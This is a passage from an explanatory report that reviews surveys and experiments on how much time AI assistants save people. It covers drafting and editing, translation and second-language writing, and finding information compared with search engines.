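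|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | US workers aged 18 to 64, second quarter of 2026 | Extra hours needed last week without AI | 5.6%* | 2.2% |
| Census Bureau | US workers, March 2026 | Extra hours needed last week without AI, or none, or time lost | 4.6% to 6.5%* | 1.8% to 2.5%* |
| Seven-country survey, US part (Bick and colleagues) | US workers, 2025 and early 2026 | Extra hours needed last week without AI | 6.1% | 2.3% |
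| Seven-country survey, European part (Bick and colleagues) | Workers in six countries, 2025 and early 2026 | Extra hours needed last week without AI | 4.8% in the lowest country | 1.4% |
| European Central Bank (Cyprus Mail) | Euro area workers, 2026 | Hours saved per week | 7.7% (median) | 3.8% |
| Bank of Korea (Suh and Oh) | Korean workers, May and June 2025 | Change in weekly hours on each main task | 3.8% | 1.4% |
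| OpenAI | Workers at almost 100 companies, 2025 | Time saved with AI | 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day, on days of use* | No figure |

### Why the answers differ

Surveys of AI use vary even more than surveys of time saved. TechInformed describes a US Federal Reserve staff note that compares three of them. About 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, and an estimated 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right, because large firms employ many people and staff can use a chatbot without their firm adopting one. The note also suggests that results depend on how the question is worded and how substantial the use has to be, and that some people may give the answer they think sounds best. Employees whose company has just paid for an assistant may be reluctant to say it hasn't helped them.

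The answer options also affect how much time people report saving. In the seven-country survey, 22% of users chose the lowest option, "less than 1 hour". The Census Bureau's survey added two lower options, and 38% of users chose one of the bottom three. The surveys differed in other ways, but people may take the range of options as a hint about what is normal, and some will avoid the bottom of any list. OpenAI's charts group savings into bands from none to more than 10 hours a week, a much higher top band than in either government-linked US survey.

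Bick and colleagues ask only about the previous week, which is easier to recall than a less specific period. When people estimate a typical day, they may think of one on which the assistant was especially helpful, and scaling that estimate up to a week multiplies any error. For example, a person who saves 25 minutes on each of three days saves an hour and a quarter a week. If they round this to "half an hour a day", the estimate for a five-day week becomes two and a half hours.

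People may also forget to subtract the time they spend on the assistant's mistakes. The question about extra hours should account for this time because it compares whole weeks of work, but someone who remembers only how quickly a draft appeared will overestimate the saving. Hürriyet Daily News reports that among euro area workers who used AI but did not produce more with it, the most common explanation was the time needed to check and correct its output.

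A company that sells AI can influence its survey results without making up answers, because it decides which customers to survey, whether to report savings per day or per week, and whether to publish at all. Companies may not publish disappointing results, so the surveys they publish are likely to be more favourable than the full set they carry out. But funding explains only part of the variation in the table. The European Central Bank and the Bank of Korea don't sell assistants, yet their estimates for all workers differ by a factor of nearly three.

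## Why do people find assistants helpful for drafting and editing?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the steps of writing separately: deciding what to say, drafting, revising, getting the tone right and final checking. This helps show which steps got easier, which a weekly total of hours saved doesn't. People report saving the most time on first drafts of reports. Help with tone saves them less time, but they value it because a badly worded message can damage a relationship with a client or manager.

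### Which steps get easier

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) has the most detailed figures. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. In November 2024, 300 staff filled in a one-week diary. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

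The department then adjusted the averages for wasted effort. If someone discarded Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time they spent on the task as lost.

| Step | Diary entries | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | 81 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
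| Editing written material | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Checking one's own grammar, tone or spelling | 88 | No figure | 0.1 |

For brainstorming, a chart in the same evaluation gives an adjusted saving of 0.7 hours instead of 0.5.

The time saved on editing drops from 1.7 hours to 0.4 almost entirely because of tasks that people would not otherwise have done. If someone spends 20 minutes polishing a briefing they would once have sent as it was, this method counts those 20 minutes as lost, even though they may be glad to have a better briefing. The figure for drafting barely changes because most of those reports had to be written anyway.

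Only about a third of licence holders returned a diary, and 82% of those who did had volunteered for the pilot. The volunteers were no more satisfied than staff who received a licence at random, but enthusiasts may have been more likely to fill in the diary. The ranking of the steps is probably more reliable than the hours.

A second department, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), found a more even pattern. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (DWP, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 licence holders with those from 2,535 staff without a licence. It estimated that Copilot saved 25 minutes a day on writing emails, 20 on producing or editing written material and 17 on checking grammar, tone and spelling. These are savings per day, and most office workers write emails far more often than reports. If Copilot saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) per email, two emails a day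 would save 24 minutes, almost the same as DWP's estimate for emails.

The DWP estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The estimated average saving across eight tasks rose from 11 minutes a day to 19 when the analysts adjusted for how interested people were in AI. Licences were not assigned at random, so people with licences may have differed from those without in ways the survey did not cover.

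### What the help consists of

Many people use an assistant to decide what to say before they have written anything. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a survey of students, 54% said they asked for a starting outline when planning, and 46% said they had AI order or reorganise their points. In *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), 73% of the 79 thesis writers who used AI consulted it when they were stuck, and 68% used it to plan their chapters.

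Assistants can give people a first draft to work from. A student quoted in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) said that it "feels easier to edit something already written" than to start from scratch. A draft can help even if the writer keeps little of it. One office worker interviewed for *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of why people do and don't adopt AI at work, gets eight sentences from the assistant for each newsletter story and cuts them to two or three. A legal advocate in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which is about small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, uses a generated clause to get thinking started and then probably rewrites all of it, which saves almost no typing.

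The most common way students in *Co-Writing with AI* used AI while drafting was to give it a rough paragraph, ask for better flow or a stronger argument, and keep only the suggestions they liked (49%). Some had it rephrase awkward sentences (41%) or turn bullet points into paragraphs (34%).

Help from an assistant seems to improve a text only slightly. In an experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people wrote a draft, discussed it with an assistant in about three exchanges and revised it. Quality rose by an average of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Every group received AI feedback, so some of the gain may come from revising alone. People added about 15 words when the assistant had an objective manner, compared with 7 to 9 with the other versions, two of which flattered the writer. The final texts were no better with the objective assistant than with the others.

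**Tone.** The business owners and employees in the Kenyan and Nigerian study often used AI to make a message "safe to send". They knew what they wanted to tell a client but worried about sounding rude, unclear or unprofessional, so they asked the assistant for wordings and adjusted one. This let them stop second-guessing themselves. One sales lead, who is dyslexic, uses AI to answer most emails. Several of the 19 staff DWP interviewed also used Copilot to make messages friendlier and more professional, especially for sensitive queries. Writing in a second language raises similar worries (see the next section).

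The diaries show the smallest time saving on the final check, about six minutes a task. Word processors already had spelling and grammar checkers, so an assistant has less to add.

### New text, or changes to one's own

An assistant saves people more typing by writing new text than by editing their draft, but they then have to check content they did not choose. When they ask for edits, they have already decided what to say and can usually tell at once if the assistant has altered a fact.

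Users seem to ask for changes to existing text more often than for new text. Requests for changes made up about two thirds of the writing messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied. In its summary of the study, the United Nations University concludes that ChatGPT is "more editor than author". That goes a little too far, because the text users want changed may come from a colleague or from an earlier ChatGPT answer.

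Counting messages also understates the importance of drafting. If someone asks for a complete letter and then for three rounds of changes, 75% of the requests are edits, although the assistant wrote the whole letter. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people could use an assistant while writing short stories. Edits made up 38% of their requests and full drafts 30%, yet 91% of the writers asked for at least one complete draft. In a second study with a more constrained task, 83% did.

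People's intentions can also change as they write. Many participants in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) started from a ChatGPT draft. Others asked only for ideas but then pasted the answer into their essays. One student made 11 requests and submitted a 641-word essay, 87% of which ChatGPT had written.

This may be why surveys about the role AI plays and surveys about how people use it give such different impressions. Among the thesis writers, 78% had used AI to draft or rewrite text, but only 34% described it as "a tool that writes for me", while 73% called it an editor that helps organise their thinking. Some no doubt used it mainly to rewrite their own sentences. Others may have preferred to call it an editor because that left them as the author.

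### A 2023 experiment on professional writing

The best-known evidence that assistants speed up writing comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In January and February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. The tasks were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes.

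Between the two tasks, half of the writers, chosen at random, signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so both groups had a similar interruption. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Writers earned more money for higher grades.

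On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes. The group with access took 40% less time, a difference of 11 minutes, and its grades were 18% higher (0.45 standard deviations). That group also enjoyed the task more, by half a standard deviation, and those who used ChatGPT rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5. The differences between the groups probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people with access chose not to use it and 10% to 20% of the other group used it anyway.

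Weaker performers gained the most. With ChatGPT, people who had received a low grade on the first task improved by one or two points and finished about 10 minutes sooner. People with a high first grade also saved about 10 minutes, but their grades stayed the same. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with it.

This levelling occurred because most people handed in what ChatGPT wrote, and when nearly everyone submits similar text, the grade depends much less on who submits it. A third of the group with access reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. Unedited ChatGPT answers scored as well as edited ones.

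"Weaker" here means a low overall grade, which isn't quite the same as writing badly. In a March 2023 draft, Noy and Zhang (2023) looked separately at people whose writing was poor compared with their other skills and found no clear sign that these people gained more than others.

In the same draft, people working without ChatGPT said they spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent on the rough draft fell by more than half and the share spent on editing more than doubled. In a 17-minute task, that would be more than eight minutes of editing, but the software recorded only about three minutes of activity after people pasted in the text. They may have spent the rest of the time reading, which a record of changes to the text would not show, or they may have overestimated their editing time.

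### What later studies confirmed and changed

Later experiments mostly agree with Noy and Zhang about speed. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that assistants reliably make professional, legal and academic writing faster, though whether they improve its quality is less certain.

The finding that weaker performers gain more has also held up, at least in part. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people with less education gained more from an assistant than people with more. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, though it nearly vanished on one part of the task, identifying the root cause of a problem. Scores improved for content as well as writing, so the assistant helped with more than wording.

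People may save less time in an ordinary office than in Noy and Zhang's experiment, which used tasks that someone could explain in a short prompt and that required no inside knowledge or precise facts. Two weeks later, participants who had used ChatGPT in their real jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5. About a third of those who had not used it said that it wasn't useful for their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Still, people who had tried it in the experiment were more likely to be using it at work two months later (42%, compared with 27% of those who had not).

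*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot on a much larger scale. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave it to a random half of 7,137 workers for about six months. Those workers could choose whether to use it. Microsoft, which sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers, recorded how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote.

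Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For workers who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting their inbox. They also spent less time on email outside working hours.

The 3.6-hour figure may be too high because the calculation attributes all the time saved to regular users, who were a little over a third of the people with access (1.3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.36). If occasional users also saved time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours each. The email figure also includes time saved on reading. Copilot can summarise long threads and flag messages that need a reply, so the trial doesn't show how much of the saving came from drafting.

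Documents changed less. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, an earlier report on the trial, estimated that users completed documents in 12% less time. *Shifting Work Patterns* found an average saving of about 5% for regular users, which could easily be chance. The clear exception was documents with more than one author, which regular users finished 25% sooner. These took an average of 12 days from creation to completion, so the saving was about three days, including time spent waiting as well as working. People finished documents they wrote alone no faster, although these are most like Noy and Zhang's tasks.

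The time people spent in Word, the number of documents they completed and the hours they spent in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own email independently, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings or divide writing work differently. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The trial used early versions of Copilot, and both the models and people's habits have changed a lot since.

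### What people dislike about it

Some staff interviewed by DWP said they had to check so much of Copilot's output that they saved no time, and one felt it would have been better to do the work by hand from the start. However, in 51% of the diary entries about emails at the Department for Business and Trade, people reported spending less time on quality checks with Copilot than without. An email usually contains facts the sender already knows, while a report may contain claims that somebody has to look up. The 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment leaves out most of this checking time because the tasks did not depend on accurate facts.

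*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares emails written by people and by language models in a game where players try to get a decision changed. The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's ranged from warm to curt. When a model rewrote the human emails, they moved towards the same formal, empathetic style. This probably helped in the game, because many of the human emails made the right point in the wrong tone. Someone writing to their landlord may also want this generic voice, though it is a loss in a message to a friend who expects to hear from them personally.

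People who want a draft to sound like them have to edit the assistant's version. One participant in *Context Collapse* always tweaks the final response to suit their own style, which takes some of the time the draft saved.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it (*Who Owns the Text?*, 2026). In one experiment summarised in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor. Yet they would accept lower pay in return for its help with writing, so they evidently thought the help was worth having.

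Putting in more effort seems to restore some of people's sense of ownership. They felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them, and when the tool's design encouraged longer prompts. Both take time, so a person may have to choose between finishing quickly and feeling that the result is theirs.

In one experiment, people whose message was written entirely by AI felt little ownership of it but did not name the AI as its author. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Some people would be embarrassed if a colleague or friend noticed that AI had written their message.

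The evidence about embarrassment itself is weaker. Some staff in the Department for Business and Trade pilot said that colleagues discouraged them from using Copilot, and the attitudes of their team and manager affected how much they used it. These accounts describe disapproval in one workplace, and the evaluation did not test whether embarrassment made Copilot seem less useful. Few non-users in Pew's survey avoided chatbots for fear of being judged, but people who keep quiet about using them may worry more.

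### A thank-you note and a two-page report

To use an assistant, a person has to open the program, explain the situation and wait for an answer, which takes about as much time and effort for a short text as for a long one. For emails, the prompt has to get the content, tone and style right, as *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) points out. That study tested a tool that asks the user questions and writes the email from the answers, so that they don't have to compose a prompt. Reading and correcting a draft takes longer the more text there is.

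Suppose, for illustration, that someone writes 15 words a minute, including time to think, and can read and correct a draft at 50 words a minute. They need to write a 60-word thank-you note and a 900-word report. Explaining the note to an assistant takes three minutes, because they have to say what the present was and why it mattered. Explaining the report takes ten minutes.

| Minutes | Thank-you note | Report, light checking | Report, careful checking |
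|---|---|---|---|
| Writing it alone | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Explaining it to the assistant | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading and correcting the draft | 1.2 | 18 | 45 |
| Time saved | −0.2 | 32 | 5 |

The assistant makes the note slightly slower to write. With three minutes of explanation, it saves time only on texts longer than about 64 words. It could save much more time on the report, but careful checking and rewriting at 20 words a minute uses up nearly all of that saving. If checking and rewriting slowed to below 18 words a minute, the person would be faster writing the report alone.

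The Department for Business and Trade saw something similar when it timed five of its staff, three with Copilot and two without. A short email took an average of 7 minutes 30 seconds with Copilot and 7 minutes 43 seconds without. A written summary of two reports took 12 minutes 37 seconds with it and 41 minutes 34 seconds without. Five people are far too few to establish the size of either saving. The emails written with Copilot scored higher for quality (4.7 out of 5, against 3.5), so Copilot may have been worth using for email even though it saved only 13 seconds.

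The example also applies only to someone who knows how to begin. Someone who would otherwise spend 15 minutes working out how to start could save time even on a 60-word note. A couple writing 30 thank-you notes for wedding presents could explain the task once and spread the three minutes over all of them, though guests who compared their notes might notice the similarities.

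## How useful do people find assistants for translation and writing in a second language?

People who need a translation often can't read one of the two languages, so they may be pleased with a result that is wrong. This is less of a problem when an assistant drafts an email in the user's own language, because the user can read it before sending it.

In Germany, 41% of people who use AI use it to translate, according to Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026). Bitkom, a digital industry association, surveyed 1,003 people aged 16 and over by telephone. Since 58% of them use AI, about 24% of all respondents use it to translate.

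Translation looks much less common in conversation logs, where occasional users contribute few of the messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 4.5% of ChatGPT messages as translation. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, translation was the largest of the detailed categories, at 9.1% of 37,845 conversations. These came from a service that gave people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to share their transcripts. About 39% of the conversations were not in English, so these users may well translate more than most.

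It is hard to say how much time assistants save on translation. Bitkom found that 58% of AI users save time by using AI, but that figure covers every use, and the US Census Bureau's survey groups translating with interpreting and summarising.

### Three uses of translation

How well people can check the result depends on what they want it for.

| What the person wants | Can they read the original? | Can they read the result? |
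|---|---|---|
| To understand a foreign text | No, or only partly | Yes |
| To write in a language they don't know | Yes | No |
| To improve their writing in a language they partly know | Yes | Partly |

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, how natural a text sounds, from adequacy, how much of the original meaning it keeps. Someone reading a translated menu can judge its fluency and can often catch a mistake in meaning from the context, such as an ingredient that isn't food. A learner polishing a cover letter knows what they meant to say and can recognise many words they would not have thought of. Someone who sends a message in a language they can't read can't judge its fluency or its adequacy.

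### Understanding a foreign text

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey of UK residents that found high satisfaction with machine translation when little depended on it. The paper's own experiment tested whether people notice when a translation is wrong.

Researchers recruited 452 visitors at Planet Word, a museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the building. For each of four messages, the visitor read the Spanish and an English translation, rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence. The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained awkward English, a harmless error of meaning, or an error of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. For example, a message about stepping on letters and signs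 became an instruction to write them. The right picture showed a floor with characters on it, but the translation suggested the other picture, a wall of sticky notes.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings, and the 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice either. Misleading translations made people without good Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but did not measurably reduce their confidence.

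In one experiment, awkward English put people off a translation tool about as much as misleading translations did. Their willingness to use the tool again averaged 2.81 out of 5 after awkward translations, 2.90 after misleading ones and 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning. Today's assistants write fluently in widely spoken languages, so people who rely on awkward wording as a warning sign will seldom see it. The researchers created the errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often assistants make them.

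Readers of a difficult text may not notice what a smooth translation leaves out, even when they can see the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people texts and translations side by side. Some saw translations that a language model had written to be easy to read, and others saw versions that the researchers had revised to keep more of the original. People rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but the ratings did not reliably differ for dense literary and philosophical prose. The two sets of texts also differed in genre, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the different results.

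*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reported that readers found AI translations of literature acceptable but still preferred human ones.

### Writing in a language one does not know

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers to imagine passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants rated their own Spanish at an average of 1.8 out of 5. For each of 20 English sentences with a Spanish translation, they decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person, and rated their confidence. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

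Each person then received one of four aids and decided again. The first group read a back-translation, which is the Spanish translated back into English. The second saw a table of questions about the guidance, with answers from the original English next to answers from the back-translation. The third read a language model's explanation of how good the translation was, and the fourth saw the Spanish with likely errors highlighted.

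| Aid | Correct decisions | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Mental burden (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 3.83 | 4.94 |

People made significantly better decisions with every aid than without one, except for highlighting, which marked words in Spanish, a language they could not read. They found the written explanation as helpful as the question table, but with the explanation they made significantly fewer correct decisions and more often changed a right decision to a wrong one (13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the table).

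The researchers combined confidence and accuracy in a single score. Each correct decision added the person's confidence rating divided by 5, and each wrong decision subtracted it, so the average could range from −1 to 1. The group with highlighted errors scored 0.239. If these people were equally confident in their right and wrong decisions, we can work out their average confidence:

0.239 ÷ (0.647 − 0.353) × 5 = 4.1 out of 5

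They were wrong more than a third of the time, so on this assumption they were much too confident. If they felt less sure when they were wrong, their average confidence was lower than 4.1.

People were better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. An assistant translating English into Spanish probably makes far fewer serious errors than the translations in this experiment contained, so most users who trust a translation will be right. But their trust is weak evidence that a particular translation is correct.

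Anyone can ask an assistant for a back-translation, but it doesn't reveal every mistake. Spanish has formal and informal words for "you", and both come back into English as "you", so a letter that addresses a judge informally would look fine. Ki and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which back-translation made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

### Improving text in a language one partly knows

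Learners can usually recognise more words than they can produce, so it is easier for them to choose between wordings than to come up with one, and an assistant can supply several. Requests to edit or comment on a text make up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages and translation 4.5%, but the editing figure does not separate people writing in a second language from people writing in their first.

Xiao, Hancock and colleagues studied what happens when people can correct a translation themselves (*Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, 2025). They paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with 45 native English speakers for text conversations about choosing somewhere to live. The immigrants, who rated their own English 4.6 out of 7 on average, wrote in Mandarin, and software translated their messages into English. One group could show their partners how good they thought each translation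 was. A second could edit the English before sending it, and a third could edit it with suggestions from a language model.

People who could edit had more influence over what they said in English, and these pairs exchanged more information. But their conversations had less depth, and the partners ended up less aligned than pairs who used the marks. Perhaps editing distracted people from the conversation, or perhaps the marks helped the native speaker see when to ask what a message meant. The results need repeating because each group had only about 15 pairs, but they suggest that someone can feel more in control of their English without communicating better.

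Students also write in a second language to learn it. *Exploring how EFL students talk to and through AI to develop texts* (2026) describes two-hour workshops for 44 students learning English at five Hong Kong secondary schools. The students learned to write prompts, then used ChatGPT to help write an article of up to 500 words on a topic such as the benefits of tai chi for tourists. ChatGPT could improve the article without helping them learn English.

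### What a conversation adds

A dedicated tool such as Google Translate mainly translates text. With an assistant, the user can also explain that a letter is for a landlord, ask for a politer version, or ask why it used a particular phrase.

Quality alone does not give people much reason to choose between assistants and dedicated translation systems. *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (2025) found ChatGPT competitive with two well-known commercial systems for Japanese and English, but it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and used quality scores instead of ordinary users' opinions. Some people use both. Of 30 respondents to a survey on ChatGPT in translation work for *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), 17 also used other AI tools, and 8 named Google Translate.

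In the Japanese study, ChatGPT translated better when it received a whole document than when it worked sentence by sentence. Instructions can adapt a translation to one person's taste. In *Science Across Languages* (2025), five scientists compared two translations of an excerpt from their own papers, and three preferred the one that kept some technical terms in English. Korean speakers tended to favour English terms more than French speakers did, so no single default would suit everyone.

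More elaborate instructions do not always improve translations. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which some types of prompt made translations worse when researchers applied them indiscriminately across models. An assistant's explanation of its wording may also persuade users who cannot check it, as the written explanations did in the COVID-19 experiment.

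Most translation conversations in the Australian data ended after the first answer, so the users did not go on to explain the context or ask for changes. Some may have explained the context in their first message.

Professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) had mixed results when they asked language models for translations. Two used the models only on short fragments because they felt they had less control over longer texts. Another found them fair for Standard French but inadequate for Quebec or colloquial French. The translators were more positive about using the models for reference, and one found them better than dictionaries for defining words in Sanskrit and other old Indian languages. Correcting machine output can speed up professionals' work, according to research cited in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, but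 a person with limited English can't correct it as quickly or reliably.

### Languages with less text online

Language models work best in languages that are common online, because they have more text to learn from. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. People in Asian and African countries used English far more than you would expect from the languages spoken there. Conversations in languages that the models handled badly were especially rare.

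This suggests that people found assistants less useful in those languages, though the study did not ask them. Schoolwork may explain some of the use of English. It was the leading use in two thirds of countries and was most common in poorer ones, and many schools in Africa and South Asia teach in English. On the other hand, the sample excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it probably left out many people who tried the chatbot in their own language and gave up. Assistants have also improved in many languages since 2024.

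Even speakers of very widely spoken languages may use assistants in English. Most Hindi speakers surveyed for *RealityTest* (2026) said they used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. Some of the Hindi speakers may be just as comfortable in English, but the others are asking questions and reading answers in a second language, which takes more effort and makes mistakes harder to notice.

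### Medical and legal settings

People who don't speak the local language may need translation most when they are ill or in legal trouble. Migrant workers have used AI to navigate health care systems, according to research reviewed in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026). An imperfect translation may greatly help someone who could not otherwise read a hospital letter. But a mistake about a dose or a court date could do serious harm, and the reader may have no reason to suspect it.

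In the UK, public service staff often use machine translation at work without formal training, according to research cited by Xiao and colleagues in their museum study. Back-translation can help them check the output. In a 2023 study of medical translation cited by Ki and colleagues, it helped people detect critical errors better than an automatic quality score did. Asking a bilingual colleague is safer, but finding one may take more time than the assistant saved.

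## Do people find answers faster with an assistant than with a search engine?

In one experiment, an assistant halved the time people spent on a well-defined question, but in another, a chatbot made people slower at finding something they liked. People who ask a question often know too little to judge the answer, and in the first experiment nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check it.

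### How the two differ

To find out which of two cars has more luggage space for its length, someone using a search engine turns the question into keywords, looks through the results, opens a page or two, finds four measurements and does some arithmetic. With an assistant, they type the question and read one answer, which saves the time those steps take.

Browsing and comparing search results also gives people a chance to notice mistakes. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, point out that a results page shows who published each source and whether the sources disagree. According to *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, people may skip this step because a ready-made answer is convenient. A careful user can still open the assistant's sources, but that means doing much of the search themselves.

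People are used to splitting a complicated question into simple searches. Of Bing queries about popular SUVs in the first half of 2022, 63% named one vehicle without mentioning a feature such as its length.

### Choosing between two products

In spring 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person either a search engine that used Bing's results or an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. The assistant answered from what the model had learned in training, showed no sources and could not refer back to earlier questions.

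Participants pretended to run a delivery business and chose between two SUVs in each of five rounds. The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length.

| Measure | Search engine | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four rounds | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, last round | 93% | 47% |
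| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The small difference in accuracy in the first four rounds could easily be due to chance. For the last round, the researchers deliberately picked a car that the model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model mixed up the car's cargo space figures for seats up and seats folded, which made the better car look worse.

Of the 51 people with the assistant, 30 asked a single question in that round, and 23 of those 30 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions. Another 11 asked four or more smaller questions, and all of them received correct figures and chose the right car. An assistant is quick because people can ask everything at once, but doing so produced most of the errors in this round.

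Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to refine the question or ask again about one of the cars. The assistant and search engine groups also rated their results equally reliable, so the assistant's users seem not to have noticed the errors.

A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether a warning would help. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, so the researchers coloured a measurement red if GPT-3, an older model, assigned it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red highlights, a second also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw plain text. On the difficult choice, 26% of people who saw plain text were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

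Highlighting worked because it led people to make more queries. Most people with plain text decided after one query, while most of those with highlights made at least two, which took some extra time. People with highlights rated the experience slightly lower (3.9 and 3.7, against 4.2 for plain text), though the differences could be due to chance.

Checking was unusually effective in the experiment because, on the difficult choice, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query after the first. A second question would therefore usually correct the error. In ordinary use, an assistant can repeat its mistake, and it can be wrong about an answer it rated as highly probable.

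### Finding something one likes

People doing the car task had a precise question to answer. Spatharioti and colleagues expected assistants to have an even greater advantage in open-ended searches, where people work out what they want as they go. Allu and Kagan found the opposite in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), at least for searches within one website.

The researchers asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose an event from several thousand that the ticket seller Ticketmaster listed for New York City. One group had menus for date and type of event and a search box that matched exact words. A second had only a chatbot that could recommend events from the same list, and a third had both. To measure how much participants valued the event they chose, the researchers asked whether they would prefer a ticket or cash, for amounts up to $50. One participant in 20 could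 win what they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to search properly and answer honestly.

| Average | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

The chatbot group took longer and was less satisfied than the other two groups. Its events were worth significantly less than those of the group with both tools, but the difference from the menu group could be due to chance.

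The chatbot's disadvantage was largest among the 35% of participants who started with no particular event in mind. Those who had only the chatbot valued their choice at about $16 less than those who had menus. Participants who wanted a specific artist or team did just as well with the chatbot as with menus.

Allu and Kagan suggest two reasons. The first is that chatbot users have to guess what is available, while a menu shows them. Chatbot users searched an average of 1.10 of the three main categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for menu users, and often asked for things that were not on the list. The second is that chatbot users put their effort into writing requests and waiting for replies, and then tended to pick something near the top.

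The newer GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4.1-mini, but all the models received the same list of matching events and only wrote the accompanying text. A newer assistant that could also decide how to search, or ask about the person's tastes first, might do better.

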